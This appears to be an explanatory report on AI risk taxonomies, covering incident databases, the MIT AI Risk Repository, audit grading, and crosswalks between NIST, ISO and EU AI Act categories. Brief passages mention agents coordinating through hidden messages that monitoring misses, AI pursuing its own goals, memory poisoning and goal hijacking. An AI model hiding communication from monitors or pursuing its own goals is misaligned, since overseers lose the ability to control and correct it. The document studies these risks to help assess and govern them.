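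Some categories appear in only one of the four lists. One is NIST's "value chain and component integration", which concerns the third-party data, models and software inside a product. Another is "overburdening ecosystems", from Li and colleagues, which means flooding a space meant for human work with AI output. For example, several magazines closed their online submission forms because poor AI-generated stories overwhelmed their editors.

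Li and colleagues started from earlier taxonomies, including DeepMind's, and the 499 incidents mostly fitted them. Overburdening was the only new harm they found. The earlier lists may have been fairly complete, but coders who start with a set of categories tend to find those categories, and incident databases rarely include harms that build up slowly.

Researchers can also use incidents to build a list of risks for one group of people. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) searched two incident databases for words related to young people and got 781 results. Only 153 concerned risks to or from young people that involved generative AI.

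### Forbidden uses and actual harms

One objection to a list like AIR 2024 is that it records what companies already forbid, which may differ from what harms people. Zeng and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for this.

The company documents were acceptable-use policies, which restrict what customers may do, so companies had little reason to describe their own conduct in them. Yet in 86 of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, part of the problem was how developers had collected or used data, for instance by scraping the internet without consent.

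Companies' policies also leave out some misuse by customers. Only the policy of Stability AI, which develops image models, specifically covered non-consensual nudity, though Li and colleagues found many incidents of pornographic deepfakes.

No company policy mentioned harm to workers' rights or job quality. That category came from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A taxonomy built the same way today could omit the category, even though workers face the same risk. Company policies also change for business and legal reasons. OpenAI's 2024 version, for example, dropped its earlier prohibitions on depicting violence and on military uses.

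A policy can also forbid things that do no harm. Chinese rules forbid "subverting state power", and Zeng and colleagues say that requiring companies to prevent this amounts to censorship. A model could do well in that category by refusing to criticise a government.

On the other hand, companies forbid many things because people do them. Malicious use, which acceptable-use policies try to prevent, was the most common failure mode in Li and colleagues' data, accounting for 198 of the 499 incidents. These policies can also be more specific than laws. Several name the promotion of self-harm, which government documents tend to include under broader concerns. A list that follows the wording of rules also makes it easier for a regulator to check whether a company follows them.

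Incident-based lists are also distorted, because they favour cases that attract publicity and miss both the uses of AI that employees hide and most problems that companies find in testing, which they have no duty to publish. The objection to AIR 2024 is weak for deliberate misuse, where policies and incidents largely agree, but much stronger for harms that result from a company's own decisions or that develop without anyone breaking a rule.

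### From a category to a score

Galdon Clavell and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy leads to tests that somebody has actually carried out. They conclude that almost all existing AI risk taxonomies stop at the catalogue. They work for Eticas, a company that sells audits, so this conclusion suits them. But they do follow one risk, the leakage of personal information, all the way to a grade:

1. **Category.** The taxonomy lists leakage of personal information as a risk.
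2. **Definition.** Testers choose one way in which it can happen. Here, someone gives the model personal data during use, and the model later reveals it to another person.
3. **Prompts.** Testers put email addresses into the model's context and ask for them under three conditions: with no example of a model disclosing an address, with one example, and with three.
4. **Grading.** For each answer, they check whether the address appears. GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, disclosed it in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials under the three conditions.
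5. **Score.** Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 5. The worst one determines the grade, which is E, the lowest.

The result depends heavily on the third step. A tester who tried only the first condition would have found no leaks, and an average of 45% would have hidden how easily the model could be led to leak data. Eticas took the rates from a public benchmark, DecodingTrust, so others can check them. The letter grade also involves a judgement about how much leakage is acceptable. The highest severity begins at 60% for disclosure, but at 30% for personal data that a model memorised in training, because the people concerned may not know that the model has their data. Eticas calls these thresholds a first attempt and keeps those for most other risks private.

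Leakage is unusually easy to grade because an address either appears or doesn't. AILuminate covers less clear-cut categories, such as hate, and relies on AI models to judge the responses. It then gives a system one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) similarly turns the categories of AIR 2024 into a safety benchmark. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider AIR-Bench a real step towards measurement, but object that it tests models rather than whole systems in context. They don't discuss AILuminate, whose existence suggests that actual measurement is somewhat less rare than they claim, at least for harms that show in a single response.

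A test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Reuse can make this worse. Researchers created Winogender and Winobias to study how models work out whom a pronoun refers to, but developers then adopted these datasets as general tests of bias, and later tests of image models copied their focus on gender and occupation. A developer can therefore report a good "bias" score without having tested anything about religion, age or disability.

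### Harms with no single bad answer

Loss of autonomy is much harder to turn into a test. Weidinger and colleagues identified it in the 2023 survey as one of the areas where evaluations were particularly lacking. Eticas has an Autonomy and Agency category, which includes overreliance and loss of skills, but still labels it "emerging" and keeps it off the public list until there is more evidence that auditors can use the category.

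Suppose a tester wants to measure whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers dependent. The category and a definition already exist, so the next step is to write prompts, such as "I should go to bed now", and grade whether the chatbot pleads with the user to stay. This would be a good test of one kind of manipulation, but a chatbot could answer "Good night, talk to you tomorrow" every time, get a perfect score, and still have users who can't stop coming back every night.

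The single-answer test leaves out the user and the passage of time, so it can't measure dependence. To do that, researchers would have to follow teenagers for months and record their sleep, friendships and attempts to stop. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects, such as isolation, may appear only between conversations, so even a full chat log would not show them. A company that needs a number before release can't wait for such studies and will probably use the single-answer test. Its managers may then mistake the score for evidence about dependence.

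The label "autonomy" can add to the confusion because it covers harms as different as impersonation and dependence. Autonomy was the most common category of harm in the incidents that Li and colleagues coded, but most of the autonomy incidents involving malicious use were impersonations, such as a deepfake of a company executive. Someone can find and report a fake, whereas addiction and isolation build up slowly, and Li and colleagues expect these to be largely missing from their data. A developer that tests for deepfakes could reasonably say that its tests cover autonomy, but a reader who had dependence in mind would wrongly assume that they cover that too.

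### Categories for models that act

DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy illustrated each risk with a prompt and a reply, but an AI agent plans, uses tools and acts over several steps. The words "delete the old files" are harmless in a chat but may be destructive as a command, and a tester can't grade them without knowing what the agent can access and what its user meant.

Several taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 add a category for AI agents. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which sorts risks by where they originate, now has an agentic group alongside training data, inference, output and non-technical risks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit et al., 2026). OWASP, a software security community, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025, including hijacked goals, misuse of tools and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored.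 Eticas divides its agentic category into a single agent's actions and interactions among many agents.

Other taxonomies cover particular kinds of agent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added one for AI systems that do scientific research. It sorts risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and what the damage affects. The update also added a taxonomy for robots and other physical systems, which covers physical harm as well as informational, economic and social harm.

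Adding a category is easier than testing it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate their full process, from test to grade, only for privacy and bias. For agents they mention only pilot work, so by their own standard their agentic category is still closer to a list of harms than to a tested one.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort the risks of interacting agents by who can control them:

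- Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, but none can control the others' agents.
- In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

This helps with cases that are hard to classify by harm or actor, such as the electricity-trading agents in the smart-grid scenario. If their firms trade under common market rules, the case falls under federated governance, and no single firm can stop the price swings.

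The same report describes failures that were outside the scope of the earlier lists. Agents might coordinate through hidden messages that monitoring misses, or act so fast that human supervisors can't keep up. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of the gaps in current methods. A company's risk register can therefore include a failure between its own agents and a supplier's, but the company may find no established test for it.

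## The MIT AI Risk Repository and the risks that lists leave out

Taxonomies of AI risk differ widely in what they include, so a team that adopts one of them inherits its gaps. One remedy is to combine them, and the largest attempt to do so is the MIT AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Combining the taxonomies also lets researchers count how many mention each risk and see which risks most of them leave out.

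### How the repository was built

Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They looked for documents in English that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations to and from the documents they found, and asked experts, including the documents' authors, what was missing.

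The search returned 17,288 records, too many to read, so machine-learning software ranked them by likely relevance. Two reviewers worked down the ranking until they had met several conditions, including seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row. This method can miss relevant papers. The team had picked four key papers that any good search should find, and a bug caused the first ranking to put one of them several thousand places down. A different model found it almost immediately.

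The team included 43 documents, of which only 21 came from the database search. The other 22 came from citations and experts. Experts or visitors to the website suggested all 31 documents added since then. A systematic search alone would have missed most of the current collection.

Reviewers then copied each category and subcategory of risk into the database as its source presented it, with a page number. An entry can therefore be as broad as "privacy risks" or as narrow as one way of leaking personal data.

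To build the domain taxonomy, which sorts these risks by subject, Slattery and colleagues used a method called *best-fit framework synthesis*:

1. Choose the existing scheme that best suits the purpose. They chose Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks.
2. Code the collected risks with it.
3. Gather the risks that do not fit and look for common themes.
4. Add or change categories to accommodate them, and repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

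The risks that did not fit mostly concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, security attacks, and competition or weak governance. For example, the risk that a company releases an unsafe model to beat a rival had no obvious place in a scheme about what language models do. That risk now belongs under "competitive dynamics".

The method is faster than building categories from scratch, but the starting scheme influences how coders see everything else. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this influence and tried to limit it by following their sources' wording closely.

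### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. Updates added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The repository now has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and Slattery and colleagues could place 87% of the risks in the domain taxonomy. Most of the others lacked detail or, like an entry that read only "governance - regulation", did not describe a risk.

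The table below shows the seven domains and their 24 subdomains. The percentage after each subdomain is the share of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version that mention it.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (17%) | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (59%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (37%) | 12% | 68% |
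| Misinformation | False information (37%); loss of consensus reality (16%) | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%); disinformation and surveillance (51%); fraud and manipulation (40%) | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency (33%); overreliance and unsafe use (32%) | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (41%); environmental harm (38%); devaluation of human effort (35%); governance failure (30%); competitive dynamics (21%) | 19% | 76% |
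| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness (56%); AI pursuing its own goals (48%); lack of transparency (33%); dangerous capabilities (25%); multi-agent risks (5%); AI welfare and rights (3%) | 26% | 75% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, for instance because each sees only personalised content that confirms their beliefs. "AI welfare and rights" concerns harm to AI systems themselves, if they can have experiences such as pain.

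### Who uses it

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, that auditors structure audits around the seven domains, and that regulators use the entries to make vague terms such as "harm" more specific.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built a set of more than 100 controls partly on the repository. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says it maps real incidents to the taxonomy and looks for patterns. The page also reports more than 370,000 website users. These figures and testimonials show that many people consult the repository, but not whether it has helped anyone notice a risk they would otherwise have missed.

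The checklist would probably help the company with the companion chatbot. "Overreliance and unsafe use" explicitly includes emotional dependence, and "toxic content" includes encouraging harmful actions, so the checklist covers both lines of the company's risk register. The company might also add a line under privacy for the intimate details that teenagers tell the chatbot.

The company could not use the repository to decide which of these to deal with first, because the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another. It also excludes frameworks for a single sector, so a hospital would need a medical list as well.

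No one has formally tested whether outsiders apply the categories consistently. Some indirect evidence comes from GPT-4o, a language model, which assigned 83% of the risks in an earlier version of the repository to the same domain as the repository's coders did. Agreement is easier with only seven domains to choose from, so this result is little evidence of consistency across the 24 subdomains.

### How much a typical list covers

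The median document in the 65-document version mentions eight of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, a 2024 framework by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 19 according to Slattery and colleagues' table. The totals in that table appear to omit multi-agent risks, which the framework also covers, and the journal version gives a maximum of 20. The framework has no entry for AI welfare, loss of consensus reality, unequal performance across groups or the devaluation of human effort.

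Coverage looks much higher when measured by the seven broad domains, of which the average document covers 66%. A framework gets credit for "socioeconomic and environmental harm" if it mentions unemployment, even if it omits competition between developers and the concentration of power. A team that checks its list only against the domains could easily conclude that the list is nearly complete.

Some subdomains are rare however one counts. AI welfare accounts for under 1% of the risks, while competitive dynamics and loss of consensus reality account for 1% each. In the 74-document version, AI welfare still appears in only two documents, and multi-agent risks appear in 7% of them.

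### Why the same risks go missing

If each list had different gaps, combining 74 of them would close most of the gaps. The worry is that the lists tend to miss the same things. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People who write lists borrow from earlier lists, so a risk that the early ones missed tends to stay missing.
2. Most lists are about what a single AI system can do wrong, which leaves out risks that arise between systems, companies or states.
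3. Lists favour harms that involve a visible event.
4. The authors come from a few countries and fields, and they write about what is prominent there.

If these are true, lists will underrepresent harms that are slow, collective or mostly felt elsewhere, and adding more lists of the same kind won't help much.

Many of the 65 documents borrow from earlier work. Of the total, 20 were narrative reviews of existing literature and seven were systematic reviews, while 25 did not explain their method in any detail. The repository also counts related lists separately, such as the 2021 and 2022 taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, which cover the same 13 subdomains. Recommendations may add to the overlap, since Slattery and colleagues email each new document's authors to ask what else to include, and authors are likely to suggest work they already know.

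Developers copy much more blatantly. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a document that describes a model's uses and limits. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Nearly 53,000 of them still contained the template's unanswered request for information about risks.

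Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse the original model's card. This is understandable but risky, since adapting a model can introduce new problems. Taxonomy writers are more careful, and reviewing earlier work can also reveal its gaps, so the evidence that borrowing causes omissions in published taxonomies is only indirect.

The documents tend to consider one AI system at a time. Three of the 65 mention multi-agent risks, and about a fifth mention competitive dynamics. Documents that specify a type of AI most often discuss large language models, which encourages authors to think about what one model might output.

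However, more documents cover socioeconomic and environmental harm than any other domain, at 76%. Researchers do look beyond the individual system, but they neglect the narrower questions of how AI systems affect one another and how rivalry between developers affects safety. Developers' model cards rarely look beyond the system, since under 2% of the risks in them are socioeconomic or environmental. A model card may be the wrong place to discuss unemployment, but a company that relies on model cards to identify risks will miss it.

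Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with 967 risks from an earlier version of the repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports. They sorted all three sets into the repository's domains. The table leaves out discrimination and system failures, which together make up about four-fifths of the risks in model cards and half of the incidents.

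| Domain | Developers' model cards | Published frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The developers' column counts every mention, including copies, so a few widely reused cards influence it heavily.

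Socioeconomic harms make up 18% of the risks in published frameworks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as foresight by researchers, because systemic harms develop slowly and are hard to trace to AI. The figures would look the same if researchers exaggerated these harms, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

General news coverage offers a partial check. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles about AI that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported negative impacts and to sort those impacts into the repository's domains. Depending on the country, 25% to 45% of the articles covered socioeconomic or environmental harm.

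The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one article can count towards several domains. But the gap between 4% and at least 25% is large enough to suggest that journalists write about slow harms, and that people leave these harms out when they turn the news into a list of incidents.

This premise therefore applies mainly to incident databases and lists built from them. Researchers' frameworks include many slow harms. If anything, they underrepresent some very visible ones, since fraud, scams and manipulation make up 15% of incidents but only 5% of the risks in the 65-document repository.

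Of the 65 documents, 46 had corresponding authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. More than half of the corresponding authors were at universities, and the most common single affiliation was Google DeepMind. Slattery and colleagues narrowed the collection further by excluding documents that were not in English, because they lacked the resources to find and translate them.

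Does it matter where authors live? Allaham and colleagues found that news outlets' priorities varied by country for every domain except privacy and security:

| Domain | Highest share of articles | Lowest share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |

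Right-wing US outlets also devoted more of their articles to discrimination and toxicity than left-wing ones did (36% against 25%), but the two groups often meant different things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that an AI system had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Two people could therefore agree that "discrimination" belongs on a list of risks without agreeing at all on what to test.

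This is reasonable evidence that people in different places emphasise different risks. It is weaker evidence that existing lists omit whole categories, because Allaham and colleagues sorted the articles into the repository's own domains, which can hide harms that fit none of them well. Their study used only free English-language articles, mostly from the United States. A study of Hindi or Zulu newspapers might find larger differences.

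The argument that lists share gaps seems right, but the four causes affect different lists. Developers copy existing lists and think about single models, incident databases only record events that have already happened, and researchers mostly write from a few countries. Combining sources with different weaknesses should therefore help more than adding another academic taxonomy to the 74.

### Is a rarely mentioned risk just a minor one?

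Most lists leave out AI welfare. One could argue that this is because the topic is unimportant and that a good list should be short, which is sometimes a fair defence of an individual framework. A bank checking its loan model, for example, has no reason to discuss whether the model can suffer.

This doesn't work very well as a general explanation. Fraud is one of the most common harms in the incident data, yet only 40% of the documents mention it. Unequal performance across groups is easy to measure and affects real users, but it makes up 1% of the risks in the repository. It makes up 8% of the risks listed by developers, who see test results for their own models. Part of the difference may come from how coders distinguish unequal performance from unfair discrimination.

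AI welfare is harder to judge, because whether it is a minor risk depends on whether AI systems can have experiences, now or later, and people disagree about that. Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until we can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. Somebody who considers sentience very unlikely can still accept an entry for AI welfare, since listing a risk doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it.

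Counting mentions is a poor way to judge how serious a risk is. A much more direct way is to use experts' severity ratings, which exist for the same 24 risks.

### Do the counts only measure academic fashion?

The counts largely reflect a few years of intense interest in particular technologies, since all but five of the 65 documents appeared after 2020. They also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Multi-agent risks and lack of transparency each make up 3% of all entries, but the multi-agent entries all come from three documents, while a third of the documents mention lack of transparency.

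The repository's rules affect the counts too. Slattery and colleagues exclude documents that discuss only one category of risk, which keeps out much of the specialist literature. They cite the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* but did not count it, probably because of this rule, though they did include a paper whose only mark in their table is for multi-agent risks. The small number of entries on AI welfare therefore does not mean that few researchers work on it.

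The share of documents that mention a risk is a better measure than the share of entries, because one very detailed paper can't dominate it. Showing that a risk gets too little attention requires comparing either measure with something outside the lists, such as incidents, news coverage or severity ratings.

If this objection is right and what goes into the lists depends on fashion, a risk may be missing simply because nobody was writing about it at the time. A developer who uses such a list as a checklist therefore has even less reason to assume that somebody considered the omitted risks and rejected them.

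### A taxonomy of systemic risks

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, tried to fill one of the gaps by looking specifically for harms to whole societies or economies. They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "systemic risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact", and found 1,781 documents. Three researchers independently screened the 1,452 that remained after removing duplicates, and the team used 86.

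Uuk and colleagues identify 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They list the categories alphabetically, without ranking them or judging how plausible they are.

They also list 50 sources of these risks. Some are properties of a model, such as the ability to persuade people. Others could never show up in a test of one model:

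- In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations depend on the same few models, so one flaw affects all of them at once.
- *Dangerous development races* put developers under competitive pressure to neglect safety.
- *Network interconnectivity* lets a failure in one system spread to others.
- *Unclear attribution* arises when several AI components interact and nobody can tell which one caused the harm.

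This helps with harms that involve no visible event. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually build up over time, more like climate change than like an accident, and they treat the difficulty of perceiving and measuring harm as itself a source of risk. Their category "irreversible change" includes lasting damage to human relationships, so it can include harms such as many teenagers each seeing their friends a little less because of a chatbot.

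The taxonomy is also one of only two documents in the repository that mention AI welfare and one of the first three that mention multi-agent risks. Under "harms to non-humans," it includes large-scale harm to animals, which none of the repository's 24 subdomains mentions.

However, Uuk and colleagues searched for new categories using terms from the EU AI Act and a small set of papers, which included several well-known taxonomies such as those by Weidinger, Hendrycks, and Critch and Russell. They based the categories on a rapid review and planned a more thorough one. Uuk and Slattery also co-authored both projects, so agreement between the taxonomy and the repository is not independent confirmation.

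The review is limited by language and field in the same way as the repository. Uuk and colleagues included only academic literature in English and excluded newspapers, magazines and blogs. If delivery drivers in Brazil had described a new kind of harm only to Portuguese-language newspapers, the taxonomy would have missed it unless an academic had also written about it in English.

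## Mapping one risk framework onto another

Suppose the company with the companion chatbot organises its risk register by the MIT subdomains. A business customer then asks how the product handles the risks in the NIST profile, and a European regulator asks about the EU AI Act. The company can avoid a new search each time if it has a *crosswalk*, a table that links the categories of one framework to those of another.

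A good crosswalk also states what kind of link it is making. If a category is the set of cases that belong in it, then category B can relate to category A in five ways:

- **Exact:** A and B contain the same cases.
- **Broader:** B contains all of A's cases and others besides.
- **Narrower:** B contains some of A's cases and nothing else.
- **Overlapping:** A and B share some cases, but each also has cases of its own.
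- **None:** A and B share no cases.

Many machine-readable crosswalks take their labels from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. It has labels for exact, broad and narrow matches, plus "close" for categories that are nearly interchangeable and "related" for categories that are connected but different. It has no label for partial overlap, so people usually have to choose between "close" and "related".

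A table that links risks only through a "corresponds to" column hides how closely they match. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) shows the entry for hallucination in IBM's taxonomy, which lists two "related risks" from other frameworks. NIST's "confabulation" is close to a synonym, but OWASP's "overreliance" means that users trust a model too much. Users can do this even when a model rarely makes things up, and a careful user can catch a hallucination before it does any damage. A company that treated both links as equivalent might reduce its model's errors and then wrongly report that it had dealt with overreliance.

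### Privacy in four frameworks

Every framework in this example relates to privacy, but the links between them differ in kind. The mapping starts with the MIT subdomain on privacy, which covers "obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information".

| Link | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT subdomain to "data privacy" in the NIST profile | Overlapping, and close | Both cover leaks. NIST's definition names unauthorised use of personal data, while MIT's names inference. |
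| NIST "data privacy" to control A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | None, though related | The control is an activity, carrying out an impact assessment, which may uncover privacy problems along with many others. |
| ISO control A.5.2 to Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act | None | The article requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, which is a different activity from assessing impacts. |
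| MIT subdomain directly to Article 15(5) | Overlapping | The article covers attacks on confidentiality, but also attacks such as data poisoning that may involve no personal data. |

The ISO row is the easiest to get wrong because it matches harms with activities, which can never be the same thing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give this as their reason for never marking an ISO control as an exact match for a risk. They mark control A.5.2 as a close match for discrimination, but even that seems too strong, since nobody could use the two interchangeably.

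People can also disagree about a link between two harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues marked their category for leaks of personal information as an exact match for the MIT subdomain, but "broader" would be more accurate because the MIT subdomain also includes obtaining and inferring information. They write that mapping the risk once provides evidence for seven frameworks at the conceptual level. However, a test that counts leaked email addresses provides no evidence about whether a chatbot can infer that a user is pregnant.

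Galdon Clavell and colleagues marked Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act as narrower than their category, which is right if one reads only its words about confidentiality attacks. A company that relied on this link alone would miss the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, because it is separate from the AI Act. The researchers link to the GDPR indirectly, through a vocabulary of data protection terms.

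### Chains of approximate links

If category A is linked to B and B is linked to C, then A is linked to C when both links are exact matches or when each category is broader than the one before. If the categories only overlap, A and C may not be linked.

Suppose the chatbot infers from a teenager's questions that she is pregnant and starts to mention it. This belongs in the MIT subdomain, which overlaps with NIST's "data privacy". NIST's "data privacy" in turn overlaps with Article 15(5), because some attacks expose personal data. A program that followed both links would send the company to a rule about resisting attacks. But no one attacked the chatbot, and better security would not stop it from making the inference.

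Published links can produce the same kind of error. Galdon Clavell and colleagues mark their category for unequal outcomes among protected groups as a close match for both Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans social scoring, and Article 10, which requires good data governance for high-risk systems. Each link is defensible, but chaining them treats the ban as close to the data requirement, as if a company could legally run a social scoring system if its training data were good enough. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that the two articles are distinct.

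SKOS allows for this problem. Software may chain exact matches automatically, but the standard deliberately doesn't permit the same for close ones.

### Crosswalks and tools

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks that map the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to other documents. They include an August 2025 revision of the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 (AI risk management) and a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005 (impact assessment). NIST staff check submissions against several conditions, including that the crosswalk accurately reflects NIST's framework. The conditions don't mention accuracy about the other document, so a listing is weaker evidence that the crosswalk represents that document correctly.

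The NIST AI Risk Management Framework mostly describes activities, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A crosswalk from it to an ISO process standard therefore matches activities with activities. This can help a company avoid doing the same work twice, but it won't show which risks the company has missed.

IBM's AI Atlas Nexus, formerly Risk Atlas Nexus, is a tool for linking lists of risks. According to *Concepts*, a page of IBM's documentation, it contains IBM's own taxonomy and others, including AILuminate, AIR 2024 and those of OWASP, NIST and MIT, along with mappings between them. IBM's schema includes exact, close and broad matches, so it can express distinctions that the hallucination page leaves out. Bagehorn and colleagues keep the mappings in a shared file format called SSSOM, in which each link is a separate row that others can inspect and correct.

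The tool is meant for companies that have already sorted their models and tests by one taxonomy and don't want to start again with another. It also links risks to safeguards, such as software that detects biased output, so a wrong link between two risks can lead the tool to recommend the wrong safeguard.

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) instead provides an *ontology*, a formal model of concepts and their relations that software can search and reason with. It has 56 concepts, such as "AI system", "risk source" and "impact", and 61 relations, such as "has risk". The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific concepts, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

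Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate both on Uber's facial recognition check for drivers. Drivers could lose their contracts if the system failed to recognise them twice in a row, and the failures particularly affected ethnic minorities. AIRO represents the system, its purpose, the drivers and the harm as separate items joined by named relations. Software can then use five of the concepts (domain, purpose, capability, user and affected person) to check whether a system belongs to one of the AI Act's high-risk categories.

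Golpayegani and colleagues also had to reconcile conflicting sources when building AIRO. The AI Act defines risk through the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's definition includes gains. They wrote a new definition limited to harm and distinguished a "consequence" for someone's objectives from an "impact" on people, society or the environment. They record the source of each borrowed definition, so readers can see whether it comes from the law or a standard.

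Some evidence suggests that people find AIRO useful. Of 63 works that cite it, 22 reuse the ontology, and IBM built on it for its own tool. A community group of the World Wide Web Consortium has also merged AIRO and VAIR into a vocabulary originally designed for data protection, which should help companies that must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. However, Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies on only three examples, one of them invented. The AI Act also keeps changing. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of it, and the EU amended it again in July 2026.

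### Which risks governance documents cover

A shared set of categories lets researchers compare very different kinds of documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET used the 24 MIT subdomains to classify AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI. CSET reports that the two groups compared five language models with six human reviewers in a pilot on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update covering more than 1,000 documents.

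Security vulnerabilities, governance failure and lack of robustness received the most coverage, followed by privacy and transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found the least coverage for AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 US federal documents more closely. It distinguishes a brief mention of a risk from "good coverage", which requires clearly described measures, typically at least a paragraph. The table compares these results with the share of published risk frameworks in the 65-document version of the MIT repository that mention each subdomain.

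| Subdomain | Risk frameworks that mention it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
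| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Multi-agent risks are rare in both sets of documents. Concentration of power is common in the risk frameworks but almost absent from the federal documents, while competition between developers is more common in the federal documents. Many of the federal documents are narrow (one concerns research on flood forecasting), but that would lower the percentages for every risk. It can't explain why concentration of power falls from 41% in the frameworks to 3% in the federal documents while security rises from 37% to 49%.

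The number of documents that cover a risk depends heavily on how coverage is defined. If a crosswalk counted every mention as coverage, its privacy row would include 184 documents, but only 48 of them describe clear measures. In every subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mention it provide good coverage.

These counts measure attention more than legal protection. They include bills that never became law, and AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Hung and colleagues found little AI-specific coverage of finance, for example, though many other regulations apply to banks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to overstate the coverage of documents that contained language about governance. This probably inflates the figure for governance failure, and the Initiative has not yet finished a systematic validation.

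### OpenAI's framework on the MIT subdomains

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same 24 subdomains to a single company's policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework prioritized evaluating biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The paper matches these to three subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. The framework requested research, but not systematic evaluation, on three more subdomains (competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of robustness). It allowed but did not require evaluation of the other 18, which include privacy and overreliance.

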